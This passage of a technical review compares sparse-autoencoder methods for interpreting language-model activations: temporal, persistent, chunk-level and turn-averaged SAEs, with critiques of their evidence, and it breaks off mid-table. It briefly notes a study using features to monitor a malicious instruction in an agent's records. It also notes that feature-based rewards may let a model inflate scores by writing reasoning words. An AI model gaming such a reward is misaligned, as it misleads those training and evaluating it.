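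To look for the reason, the researchers trained a T-SAE with 24,576 features on layer 16 of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on all the problems. They then kept the T-SAE fixed and applied it to versions of the model trained on easy, medium or hard problems. They scored each feature by how strongly and broadly it responded to a set list of reasoning words, compared with other tokens. The scores of 35 features rose only with training on hard problems, compared with 5 features for easy problems and 4 for medium ones.

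This score has a built-in weakness that Ma and colleagues found in candidate reasoning features, which often follow stock words. Several features in the study look tied to words or symbols. One fires on the equals sign in calculations such as "4 · 2 = 8", another on "There" in "There are 9 such numbers", and a third mainly on "is". The larger number of features for hard problems also calls for caution, because the study interprets only a handful of those specific to hard problems as steps in a proof, such as drawing an implication, and considers the rest most likely to be statistical artefacts.

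The researchers chose a T-SAE because reasoning unfolds over many tokens, and they say a controlled comparison with an ordinary SAE supports this choice. In the comparison, they sort features by the token on which each one activates most strongly.

| Type of token | Ordinary SAE features | T-SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning words | 2,837 | 2,875 |
| Digits | 4,044 | 3,447 |
| Punctuation and spaces | 1,987 | 1,178 |
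| Structural tokens | 217 | 989 |
| All of the 200 most frequent tokens | 16,783 | 16,187 |

The T-SAE has fewer features that peak on digits and punctuation, but almost the same number that peak on reasoning words. In both dictionaries, about two thirds of the features peak on one of just 200 tokens. The study doesn't use the ordinary SAE's features to repeat its analysis of training, so temporal consistency may have made no difference to the findings.

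The researchers also used the features to train the model. They gave each token up to 20% more or less weight, depending on how much the model's reasoning features changed in the token's sentence and later ones. When all eight answers to a problem received the same grade, the model had nothing to learn from the grades, so the researchers ranked the answers by the strength of these features instead.

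| Training | Average score on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 30.91 |
| All problems, as given beside the new method | 36.67 |
| All problems, as given in the full results | 37.63 |
| Medium problems only | 38.08 |
| With T-SAE feature signals | 38.40 |

The study gives two different results for training on all problems, so the gain from the features is either 1.7 or 0.8 points. Restricting training to medium problems achieved nearly as much. Most of the larger gain, 1.3 of the 1.7 points, comes from two more correct answers on AIME 2024, a test of 30 problems, where the score rose from 10.00% to 16.67%. The baseline for hard problems is also doubtful, because its five scores are identical to those of the untrained model.

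Ranking answers by their features may also reward text that merely looks like reasoning, a risk the researchers acknowledge. A model could raise its score by writing "therefore" more often. The researchers limit this risk by using the ranking only when the checker can't separate the answers. They didn't repeat the training with features from an ordinary SAE or with randomly chosen features, so even a reliable gain would not show that the T-SAE caused it.

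## Is a feature that stays active over many tokens a semantic one?

The T-SAE relies on two claims that are easy to confuse, though either could be true without the other. The first is that semantic features persist, so a feature for a subject stays active while the text is about that subject. The second is that persistent features are semantic, so any feature that stays active over many tokens has to do with meaning.

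A footballer's biography might mention once that he has asthma. A feature that fires on "asthma", "inhaler" and "wheezing" in any text is semantic, but it would be active for only a few words of this book. A file in JSON, a format for storing data, has braces and quotation marks throughout, so a feature for JSON would stay active from beginning to end, whether the file lists vaccines or football results.

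| | Follows a subject or meaning | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Active through most of the text | plant biology in a textbook chapter | JSON formatting in a data file |
| Active briefly | asthma in the footballer's biography | the word "the" |

The contrastive loss favours everything in the top row. If many semantic features are brief, the high-level group will miss them, which is a problem for someone who wants to find every mention of a dangerous topic. The group will also be less useful as a summary of what a text is about if many persistent features aren't semantic, because it will fill up with formats, languages and styles.

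*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions, which is some evidence that semantic features don't always persist. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* provides evidence on both claims. Its method learns how long each feature's past activity should affect its current activity, rather than fixing in advance which features should be steady.

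### Persistence in ordinary SAEs

The researchers first tested whether ordinary features leave a lasting trace in the model. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, at the same layers as Bhalla and colleagues. For each feature $j$, they measured how far the activation at token $t$ points along the feature's direction, $p_t = \mathbf{d}_j^{\top}\mathbf{x}_t$. This number is usually higher than average when the feature fires. Their measure of persistence is the share of that rise which remains $\tau$ tokens later:

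$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+\tau} \mid f_t > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_t\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_t \mid f_t > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_t\,]}$$

Suppose the average of $p_t$ is 2 over all tokens and 10 where the feature fires. If it averages 4 at the sixteenth token after the feature fires, then $R_j(16)$ is (4 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.25. The measure uses the model's activation instead of the SAE's output, so it can be above zero even when the feature has stopped firing.

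For comparison, the researchers made documents by joining sentences so that no two neighbouring sentences came from the same source. This kept the grammar within each sentence intact but removed the continuity between sentences.

In natural text, the median BatchTopK feature on Pythia kept 62% of its rise at the next token, 16% after 64 tokens and 10% after 512. The Matryoshka features kept 50%, 11% and 6%. On Gemma, 3–4% remained after 512 tokens. In shuffled text, persistence fell to about zero at long distances. Power laws fitted to the decline had exponents of about 0.32 for natural text and about 0.9 for shuffled text, so each doubling of the distance leaves about 80% of the persistence in natural text and a little over half in shuffled text.

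The difference is clear, but it doesn't show that the model carries the feature's information forward. An article on vaccines repeats the word "vaccine". A feature for that word would have a higher average activation at later tokens even if the model retained nothing from earlier mentions, because some of those tokens are new mentions. Shuffling sentences removes this repetition. It also removes the document's subject, language, format and style, so the comparison can't show which of these persisted.

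The researchers then tested whether past features help to rebuild later activations. They kept each SAE fixed and added a correction based on the features from $\tau$ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t^{\text{ctx}} = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t + W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{w}_\tau)\,\mathbf{f}_{t-\tau}$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}_\tau$ holds one learned weight for each feature, so a past feature can add only to its own direction. The average weight for the BatchTopK SAEs is about 0.07. At that weight, a feature that had strength 10 at the previous token adds 0.7 at the current token.

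Using the previous token's features removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's error on Pythia and about 0.40% on Gemma. Using features from 32 tokens back removed 0.22% on Pythia and none on Gemma. Using past features from shuffled text made reconstruction slightly worse. Between 76% and 91% of the weights for the previous token were positive, which means many features had some tendency to carry over, but a sizeable minority had none.

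These gains are real but tiny. On Gemma, the SAE leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.40% of the error explains only another 0.1% of the variance. If the activation at every token contained a strong record of the subject along each feature's direction, we might expect past features to help more. But an ordinary SAE may already capture most of that record from the current activation, leaving little for past features to add.

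### A separate memory for each feature

A Persistent SAE builds this carry-over into the dictionary. Its encoder works like that of a BatchTopK SAE and gives each feature a new strength, $a_t$, at every token. The decoder then uses a running average of these strengths, which the researchers call the feature's state:

$$h_t^{(j)} = \lambda_j\, h_{t-1}^{(j)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_t^{(j)}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

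Each feature has its own learned persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$, between 0 and 0.999. The table shows the state of a feature at the token where it fires with strength 10 and at the next five tokens, where it doesn't fire.

| Coefficient | When it fires | 1 token later | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

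With a coefficient of 0.1, the state is strong immediately but nearly gone two tokens later. With 0.9, it starts at only a tenth of the feature's strength, but more than half of that remains after five tokens. If the feature fired with strength 10 on ten tokens in a row, its state would reach only 6.5.

A feature with a high coefficient barely responds to a single mention of asthma. An asthma feature needs a low coefficient to help rebuild the activation at that word, so a fast feature isn't necessarily shallow.

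Training adjusts the coefficients only to improve reconstruction, and no part of the loss directly rewards persistence. When all features on Pythia had to share one coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, which is almost no memory. With separate coefficients, the median was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.44, so most features were fast and a few were much slower. Starting the coefficients at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 made almost no difference to the final distribution. Training on sequences of 512 tokens instead of 32 raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15.

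Even slow features retain their state for only a phrase or perhaps a sentence. A coefficient of 0.44 leaves less than 2% of a feature's state after five tokens. The slowest example given for Pythia, a feature for ethnic diversity and discrimination, has a coefficient of 0.70 and keeps 17% after five tokens. On Gemma, a feature for cosmology has a coefficient of 0.92 and keeps 65%. These features have to keep firing to stay active through a long passage.

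Larger models tended to have slower features. Across seven Pythia models, the median coefficient rose from 0.125 in the smallest to 0.338 in the largest (12 billion parameters). The researchers suggest that larger models devote more features to long contexts, but they haven't tested this. Even in the largest model, the typical feature loses nearly all of its state within five tokens.

The memory doesn't improve reconstruction much. The Persistent SAE explains about 93% of the variance on Pythia and 73% on Gemma, almost the same as a BatchTopK SAE. Its state has around 500 non-zero entries per token, compared with about 20 in an ordinary SAE, but most of the 500 are small remnants of earlier activity. Using only the 40 largest gives nearly the same reconstruction. The method's value therefore depends on whether sorting features by persistence reveals anything about them.

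### Slow features and the current subject

The researchers call the 164 features (1%) with the highest coefficients slow, and the half with the lowest coefficients fast. They joined segments of MMLU questions from different subjects, such as astronomy, business ethics and European history, and trained a linear probe to identify the current subject at every token. They tested the probe on questions that weren't in its training data, so features that merely recognised a training passage couldn't raise the score. The T-SAE's original probes may have had this weakness.

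The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random token from a subject above a random token from another subject. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In both models, the slow features scored about 0.8, almost as well as features chosen using the subject labels.

The researchers also smoothed the features of an ordinary SAE after training. They kept the encoder of a BatchTopK SAE fixed and applied the same running average to its features, with either one coefficient for all features or a learned coefficient for each. The table gives the AUC on Gemma when the probe may use 1%, 10% or all of the features.

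| Features | Order in which the probe receives them | Fraction of variance explained | 1% | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | random | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with coefficient 0.9 | random | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with learned coefficients | slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | random | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
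| Persistent SAE | slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The Persistent SAE concentrates information about the subject in a few features. The slowest 1% of its features score 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1%. Adding learned coefficients to an ordinary SAE after training doesn't achieve this, so training the features and their memories together seems to matter.

But the highest score in the table, 0.91, comes from a running average of all the features of an ordinary SAE. The researchers count this method's poor reconstruction against it. The objection is fair if the averaged features have to rebuild the activations, but someone who only wants to follow the subject could use the averaged features for the probe and the original ones for reconstruction. For that purpose, an ordinary SAE with a running average looks at least as good, provided the user doesn't need a short list of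 features.

Averaging also explains much of the slow features' steadiness. On Bhalla and colleagues' smoothness score, where lower means steadier, the slow features' states scored 0.05 on Pythia and 0.03 on Gemma. Before averaging, the same features scored 0.21 and 0.26, making them less steady than the ordinary SAEs in the study. The researchers acknowledge that the slow states are smooth partly by construction.

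They found a similar effect when they joined sentences on biology, physics, business ethics and government, and compared the tokens' slow features after subtracting the sequence's average. Tokens from the same sentence were more similar than tokens from different sentences, by 0.57 for the averaged states but only 0.03 for the strengths before averaging. The researchers conclude that the states gather weak evidence over many tokens. However, as with TFA's predictable part, averaging over the past makes neighbouring tokens similar whatever the features represent. Averaging random features over the same length of text would be a useful control. The result also comes from a single sequence.

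The probe results are stronger evidence, because averaging alone can't make questions on the same subject resemble each other. Persistence is therefore a useful way to find features that carry subject information without needing labels. But the results don't show that most slow features are semantic. On Gemma, the slowest 0.5% scored 0.79 on their own, and the other half of the slow group added almost nothing to the probe. Those features might repeat the same subject information or respond to something else.

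### Punctuation, style and explanations

Slow features were harder to explain than fast ones. Their average autointerpretability score was 0.79 on Gemma and 0.84 on Pythia, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 for fast features. To make the comparison with ordinary SAEs fair, the judge model predicted each feature's strength at individual tokens before averaging.

The test suits a feature that fires on a fixed string. The fast examples include the phrase "all of", the word "In" at the start of a sentence and the word "function" in JavaScript code. The slow examples include weather and climate, high-performance cars, ethnic conflict and personal growth. A judge given a description such as "weather and climate" can predict which texts will activate the feature but not which words within them. The researchers therefore argue that the test suits persistent features poorly. The low scores could also mean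 that some slow features respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and the averages can't distinguish the two explanations.

The examples are more favourable than the averages because the researchers selected only features that scored above 0.85, which is higher than the average score for slow features in either model. The later version of the paper places the slow examples in the slowest 1%. That can't be right for Pythia, because three of its five examples have coefficients of 0.37 or 0.38, below the reported 95th percentile of 0.44. An earlier version placed them in the slowest 10%, which is more plausible.

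The slower features also fired relatively more at punctuation and conjunctions. The researchers sorted features into fifths by persistence and compared how often each fifth fired at a part of speech with how common that part of speech is. Punctuation and conjunctions often mark where one part of a text ends and another begins, so the model might collect information about a clause there. A slow feature that fired at these points could carry the subject into the next clause.

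A feature could also stay active over many tokens for purely grammatical reasons. For example, it could fire at every comma and stay partly active until the next one. In a text full of commas, it would look much like a topic feature. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether a slow feature fires at commas in texts on every subject or only on some.

The probe also does not separate subject from style, and the T-SAE's MMLU probes have the same weakness. Some slow features may therefore be more like the JSON feature than the plant biology feature.

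The study also includes a monitoring test in which slow features tracked a malicious instruction in an AI agent's records longer than the other features did.

### Topics that several features share

A text's subject might persist even if no single feature for it stays active. A passage on football could activate a feature for players at one word, one for scores at another and one for leagues at a third. Each feature would be active only briefly, but the group as a whole would stay active for as long as the text was about football.

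Such groups appeared in the Persistent SAE. Each feature had eight "partners", the features that fired most often within 16 tokens of it, relative to chance. The groups in Pythia included ones for sports, clinical studies and family.

They then tested on Gemma whether these groups stay active across documents on the same subject. They followed a 256-token segment of MMLU questions with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. For each feature that fired in the first segment, they measured how active its partners were in the new document. The partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens. The feature itself showed a smaller difference, and random features with similar persistence and frequency showed none.

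This is better evidence about meaning than most tests of persistence. The text after the switch is always a new document, so passage identity can't explain the difference, although a shared style still could. The result also suggests that "semantic features persist" is too simple a claim, because part of the information about the subject lies in a changing set of related features. A method that requires each feature to be steady may miss some of that information.

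The researchers expected linking related features to improve reconstruction too. They repeated their correction experiment on a BatchTopK SAE, letting each past feature add to its partners' directions as well as its own. This improved reconstruction less than letting each past feature add to the eight directions closest to its own. They conclude that the past information useful for reconstruction lies mainly along each feature's own direction, which supports giving each feature a separate memory. But reconstruction may be a poor guide to which features share a meaning.

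### Comparison with TFA

TFA, a method from Lubana and colleagues, also uses earlier tokens, but it predicts part of each activation with an attention layer. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* compares the two methods after the same amount of training.

| Model | Method | Fraction of variance explained | The same, using the 20 largest entries | Autointerpretability | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
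| Pythia-160M | TFA | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 1,086 |
| Pythia-160M | Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | TFA | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1,112 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 76 |

The Persistent SAE is far smaller than TFA and does better on every measure. Its advantage is largest when each method is limited to 20 entries per token, because TFA's predictable part spreads its information over thousands of entries.

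The comparison slightly favours the Persistent SAE because its autointerpretability scores cover only the fast features, its easiest group to explain, while TFA's cover the whole novel part. The whole Persistent SAE scores 0.86 on Pythia and 0.85 on Gemma, still above TFA. The amount of training may matter more. Lubana and colleagues trained TFA on a billion activations from Gemma and found that it reconstructed about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. In this comparison, TFA was trained on about half as many and did clearly worse. A method with over a billion parameters may need more data than one with 76 million, so giving both the same amount isn't necessarily a fair test of what each can achieve.

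### The retrained T-SAE

The researchers also trained their own T-SAEs and got less encouraging results than Bhalla and colleagues. Persistence did not clearly separate the high-level features from the low-level ones. In t-SNE maps of tokens from five MMLU subjects, the high-level features showed only limited clusters. On Gemma, they separated European history from the other four subjects but mixed those four together. In the test with four joined sentences, tokens from the same sentence were more similar than tokens from different sentences by 0.14, about a quarter of the difference for the Persistent SAE's slow states.

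The smoothness scores also differ from the original scores. In the table, the Matryoshka SAE columns refer to the same 20% and 80% of the dictionary, and lower values mean steadier activations.

| Model | SAE | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.21 | 0.14 |

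On Gemma, the high-level features are steadier than the low-level ones, as in the original paper. On Pythia the order is reversed, with scores of 0.18 and 0.11, whereas Bhalla and colleagues reported 0.09 and 0.17. The contrastive loss is meant to make the high-level features steadier, so the Pythia result seems not to reproduce the method's most basic effect.

The study doesn't explain the reversal. One known difference is that it weights the high-level reconstruction loss by 0.2 and the full one by 0.8, while Bhalla and colleagues weight them equally. This makes the reversal more surprising, unless the researchers also weakened the contrastive loss. A lower weight on high-level reconstruction should make the high-level features steadier, because the loss pushes them less to change with every word.

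The Matryoshka SAE, which has no contrastive loss, gives a better clue. The first 20% of its dictionary scored 0.25 on Pythia, about twice the 0.12 in the original paper. The T-SAE's high-level score is 28% below that of the matching Matryoshka features here, compared with 25% in the original. This comparison is rough because the retrained T-SAE and Matryoshka SAE weight their reconstruction losses differently. Still, the contrastive loss may have worked about as well in both studies, but on features that were much less steady to begin with in this one. The smoothness score also rises with a feature's strength, so stronger features in the first part of the dictionary could cause the reversal without flickering more often.

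The researchers were also comparing the T-SAE with their own method, the Persistent SAE, which they had more reason to tune. They gave all the SAEs the same dictionary size and sparsity and trained each on about 500 million tokens, which limits how unfair the comparison could be. But between versions of the paper, the T-SAE's fraction of variance explained on Gemma rose from 0.62 to 0.70 and the Persistent SAE's from 0.66 to 0.73, while the BatchTopK SAE's barely changed. The original T-SAE reached 0.75. Differences in training or evaluation can apparently affect the results as much as the choice of method does.

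A larger problem is that the Persistent SAE's states combine many tokens, while T-SAE features use only one. Averaging greatly improved the subject scores of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and would probably help a T-SAE too, but the study doesn't test this. Until someone averages T-SAE features over the same stretch of text, we can't tell whether the Persistent SAE learns better features for subjects or mainly benefits from using more text.

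## Do longer spans work better than neighbouring tokens?

A T-SAE encodes each token separately and trains the codes of neighbouring tokens to be similar. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the token is the wrong unit for finding meaning. If they are right, the contrastive loss does not fix the underlying problem, because the SAE must still reconstruct each token's activation, which favours features for words and grammar.

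*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports that conceptual features fire on scattered tokens, though it doesn't measure how often. This is another reason not to rely on neighbouring tokens. Suppose a feature fires with strength 10 on the 3rd, 11th and 19th tokens of a 20-token reply. It is never active on two neighbouring tokens, so in the contrastive loss it only makes neighbours look less alike. Averaged over the whole reply, its strength is still 1.5.

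### Averaging before encoding

Both studies average the model's activations over a span of text and give the SAE that single vector. As in the earlier example for TFA, averaging keeps a shared topic feature at strength 1 but shrinks each word's feature from 3 to about 0.09 in a span of 32 different words. An SAE that can keep only one feature will then keep the topic.

Encoding the tokens first and averaging their features afterwards gives 32 word features and no topic feature, because the word is stronger than the topic at every token and the SAE keeps only the stronger one. Real SAEs keep many more features per token, so they would often keep the topic too. But a weak signal that lasts throughout a passage is more likely to be kept if averaging comes first.

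Averaging keeps whatever repeats, whether or not it relates to meaning. This includes language, tone, layout and frequent words. For example, if "the" fills three of the 32 positions, it still has a strength of 0.28 after averaging.

### Rebuilding a span or predicting its neighbour

Wang and colleagues compared several training targets in September 2026. They call an unbroken run of 32 to 512 tokens a chunk, and they train on pairs of adjacent chunks, A and B, from the same document. The language model processes each chunk separately, because attention would otherwise carry wording from one into the activations of the other. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two average activations and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mu_A)$ is the SAE's output for chunk A, the main losses are

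$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mean}} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2\big)$$

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk average it receives, while Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk. Joint-Chunk uses its whole dictionary to reconstruct the chunk's own average and the first half of that dictionary to predict the neighbour's.

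A made-up example shows why Cross-Chunk drops wording that Mean-Chunk keeps. Suppose each chunk's average has three perpendicular parts: its subject (strength 1), its wording (0.8) and its format (0.5). The neighbouring chunk has the same subject and format but different wording, and the SAE can use only two features.

| Features kept | Error in rebuilding the chunk | Error in predicting its neighbour |
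|---|---|---|
| Subject and wording | 0.25 | 1.53 |
| Subject and format | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Keeping the wording helps Mean-Chunk but hurts Cross-Chunk, because the neighbouring chunk doesn't share it. But the example also shows that Cross-Chunk keeps the format, along with anything else the two chunks share, such as an author's style or a character's name.

Cross-Chunk doesn't need the negatives that protect a T-SAE from collapse, because it predicts the model's own activations. These differ between documents, so giving every text the same features would predict them poorly. A dense network predicted 68% of the variance in a neighbour's average, and the first half of Joint-Chunk's dictionary predicted 67%, so the sparse code loses little of what is predictable.

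### A random sample of features

The comparison used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Every SAE had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active per input, and trained on the same one billion tokens from the Pile. Those tokens make only about five million chunk averages, so the chunk-level SAEs had roughly 1/200 as many training examples as the token-level SAEs.

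Wang and colleagues estimated how common semantic features are by drawing 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. Earlier counts of shallow features did not sample this way. For each feature, a judge model read ten texts, from different documents, that activate it strongly. A feature counted as semantic if one semantic or functional concept best explained at least six of the texts and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough on its own.

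In Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of features were high-level, compared with 17.2% in BatchTopK. The study gives a range of 16.8–17.2% for the two token-level methods, so the T-SAE's share must be 16.8%. The T-SAE and BatchTopK therefore differ by four features in samples of 1,000, which is too few to be meaningful. By this test, the contrastive loss did not make semantic features more common. Even in Mean-Chunk, about two thirds of features were not high-level.

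The contrastive loss applies only to the high-level part of the T-SAE's dictionary, which is a fifth of the whole, so its effect is harder to see in the total. If the loss had doubled the share of semantic features in that part without changing the rest, the total would have risen to about 21%. It could also have moved semantic features into the high-level part without creating more of them, as it did with steadiness in Bhalla and colleagues' tests. The study doesn't give the separate counts for the two parts that would show whether either happened.

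The judge doesn't see activation strengths, so it can't tell where in a text a token-level feature fires. It might miss a feature for asthma that fires on one brief mention in each text. It might also accept a feature for the word "photosynthesis", because the texts that activate it are nearly all about plant biology. The bias could therefore be in either direction.

Chunk-level SAEs have a clearer advantage on the study's interpretability score. However, the study instructs the labelling model to describe the topic, style or purpose of a whole 128-token text and not to look for a trigger word. A feature for "the" can't get an accurate label under those instructions. The higher scores of the chunk-level SAEs are therefore weak evidence that their features are easier to explain in general.

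### Retrieval and scientific subjects

In the retrieval test, each method receives a query chunk and ranks 749 candidate chunks by how similar their features are to the query's. One candidate, the partner, comes from the same document as the query, and the other 748 are chunks of equal length from other documents. The query and its partner share at most a tenth of their combined vocabulary. Recall@5 is the share of queries whose partner ranks in the top five. Random ranking would score below 1%.

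Cross-Chunk reached 77.0%, compared with 64.1% for the T-SAE, the best token-level method. Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level features over each chunk, so the gap isn't only due to Cross-Chunk using more text. The Persistent SAE study did not run this control for its T-SAE.

However, this test is almost the same as Cross-Chunk's training task. Cross-Chunk was trained to predict the neighbouring chunk of the same document, and the test is to find another chunk of the same document. The test also counts a chunk on the same subject from a different document as a mistake, so it measures document identity as well as meaning. Many tests of the T-SAE have the same problem.

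Persistence lift, another of the study's measures, is also close to Cross-Chunk's training task. It is the probability that a feature fires in both of two adjacent chunks, minus the same probability for two chunks from different documents. Cross-Chunk scored highest, but dictionaries whose features fire more often have an advantage on this measure. If a feature fires in a share $p$ of all chunks, its lift can't exceed $p(1-p)$, which is about 1 percentage point for a feature active in 1% of chunks and 16 for one active in 20%.

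A test on scientific papers gives better evidence about subjects because it compares different documents. Wang and colleagues encoded 2,048 texts from eight fields, including economics, physics and quantitative biology. Neighbour purity is the share of a text's nearest neighbours that belong to its field. The silhouette score measures how well the fields separate overall. The last column shows how accurately papers from 2023 or later were classified by the fields of the most similar earlier papers.

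| SAE | Neighbour purity | Silhouette | Accuracy on later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 0.086 | 74.5% |
| T-SAE | 67.8% | 0.102 | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 0.068 | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 0.100 | 77.4% |

Cross-Chunk leads on two measures by about three percentage points, and the T-SAE has the best silhouette score by a very small margin. Mean-Chunk comes last on all three, though only narrowly on purity, which suggests that a longer span alone isn't enough to bring out subjects. Cross-Chunk's gain seems to come from predicting the neighbouring chunk. The token-level methods still have purer neighbourhoods in economics and mathematics.

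### Backtracking without "wait"

Wang and colleagues looked for features that detect five reasoning patterns, including planning, inferring a rule from examples, and backtracking (revising a plan after hitting an obstacle). A language model wrote 500 passages for each pattern. The researchers used 400 to choose one feature per method and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that the feature fired on at most 5% of a sample of ordinary documents.

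Each test passage also has two rewritten versions. The cue-free version keeps the reasoning but drops words such as "wait", while the cue-only version keeps those words without the reasoning. Mean-Chunk detected 66% of the cue-free backtracking passages. BatchTopK and the T-SAE each detected under 5%, about as often as their thresholds let them fire on ordinary text.

The study also scores each method by averaging the share of cue-free passages it detects and the share of cue-only passages it correctly ignores. A feature that always fires or never fires would score 50%. Over the five patterns, BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the T-SAE 25.9%, while three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. The T-SAE's score means that its features fired on at least 48% of the cue-only passages. The T-SAE did best on the original passages, so it seems to have relied heavily on cue words.

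The rewritten passages were a harder test for the token-level methods than for Mean-Chunk. The cue-only passages had to include words that had activated the BatchTopK and T-SAE features, and the cue-free passages had to avoid them. The researchers did not do the same with words or phrases that activate Mean-Chunk's features. When Ma and colleagues tailored counterexamples to each feature, they found one feature that followed a first-person template of the form "First, I need to" rather than reasoning. Until someone tests Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature this way, the 66% is good evidence that it doesn't need the usual cue words, but weaker evidence that it detects backtracking.

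Scoring a document by its highest activation also gives a token-level feature hundreds of chances to fire by mistake. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's features over 128-token chunks before scoring, the share of cue-only passages flagged by its backtracking feature fell by 24 percentage points, but the share of originals flagged fell by 31 points. The T-SAE's results changed by at most five points. The researchers kept the same features for this check, so it doesn't show whether other token-level features would do better after averaging.

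Mean-Chunk also had the highest steering score. A judge rated how far the text moved towards a feature's description ($C$) and how coherent it stayed ($H$), both from 0 to 100, and the score was $C(0.7 + 0.3H/100)$. Unchanged text scores 50 ($C = 50$, $H = 100$), while gibberish that is unmistakably about the concept scores 70 ($C = 100$, $H = 0$). The descriptions were also written under the instructions that rule out trigger words. Mean-Chunk features may steer well, but it would be hard to show with this test that a token-level feature steers badly.

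### The T-SAE in this comparison

The T-SAE that Wang and colleagues trained may have the problem with negatives described earlier. If whole chunks entered each batch of 32,000 tokens together, as the set-up suggests, a typical token shared its batch with about 350 other tokens from its own chunk, and nearly all of them counted as negatives.

If the high-level features stayed the same throughout a chunk, picking the true neighbour would mean guessing among some 350 equally similar candidates, for a loss of about 5.9. If each feature instead lasted 15 tokens, with a new one starting at every token, the loss would be about 2.2 at the paper's temperature of 0.1. Training would therefore favour features that last for a phrase or a sentence over ones that last for the whole passage.

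This could explain why the T-SAE relied on cue words and had no more high-level features than BatchTopK. The retrieval result suggests that some longer-lasting information remained. The study therefore shows that chunk-level SAEs beat one version of the T-SAE, possibly a weak one.

### Averaging a turn of conversation

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, averages over one conversation turn at a time, where a turn is a single message from the user or the assistant. The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using about 1.58 million assistant turns. They also trained a per-token SAE on the 266 million tokens of the same conversations. They compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes and keeps slow ones.

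In one example, the assistant replied "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95," when the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged features included one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token features covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. The researchers picked this example by hand. The label may also be too specific. If the models in the training data usually got such puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle would get the same label as a feature for the error, and only testing on a correct answer could distinguish them.

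In a broader test, a language model summarised each of 2,000 turns under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and intent. A judge chose which of two lists of feature descriptions covered the summary more completely. The turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons on average. The test suits that list well, because the headings cover properties of the whole turn and the summaries avoid quoting the text.

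The size of the advantage depends on the judge and on which alternative is used for comparison. Across four judge set-ups, the average win rates were 49%, 63%, 83% and 83%, and the researchers treat the 49% as a sign of an unreliable judge. When a judge ranked five lists, the turn-averaged list came first with an average rank of 2.03, and the list made by summing an ordinary SAE's features over the turn came second with 2.36. Summing an ordinary SAE's features therefore recovers a good part of the benefit.

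### One code for each reasoning step

Researchers who study reasoning have tried other units. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) averages activations from reasoning prompts and describes them with 256 features. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of a solution its own sparse code, without averaging. An encoder reads the earlier steps and the current one, and a decoder reconstructs the current step from the earlier steps and the code. Because the decoder also receives the earlier steps, the code only has to hold what is new in the current one.

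The codes were tested by training small classifiers to predict properties of each step from them. The baseline always guesses the most common class for categories and the average for length, and it predicts first tokens from their overall frequency. First-token perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely first tokens the classifier is choosing between.

| Property of the step | Baseline | Token SAE, last token | Token SAE, all tokens | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
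|---|---|---|---|---|---|
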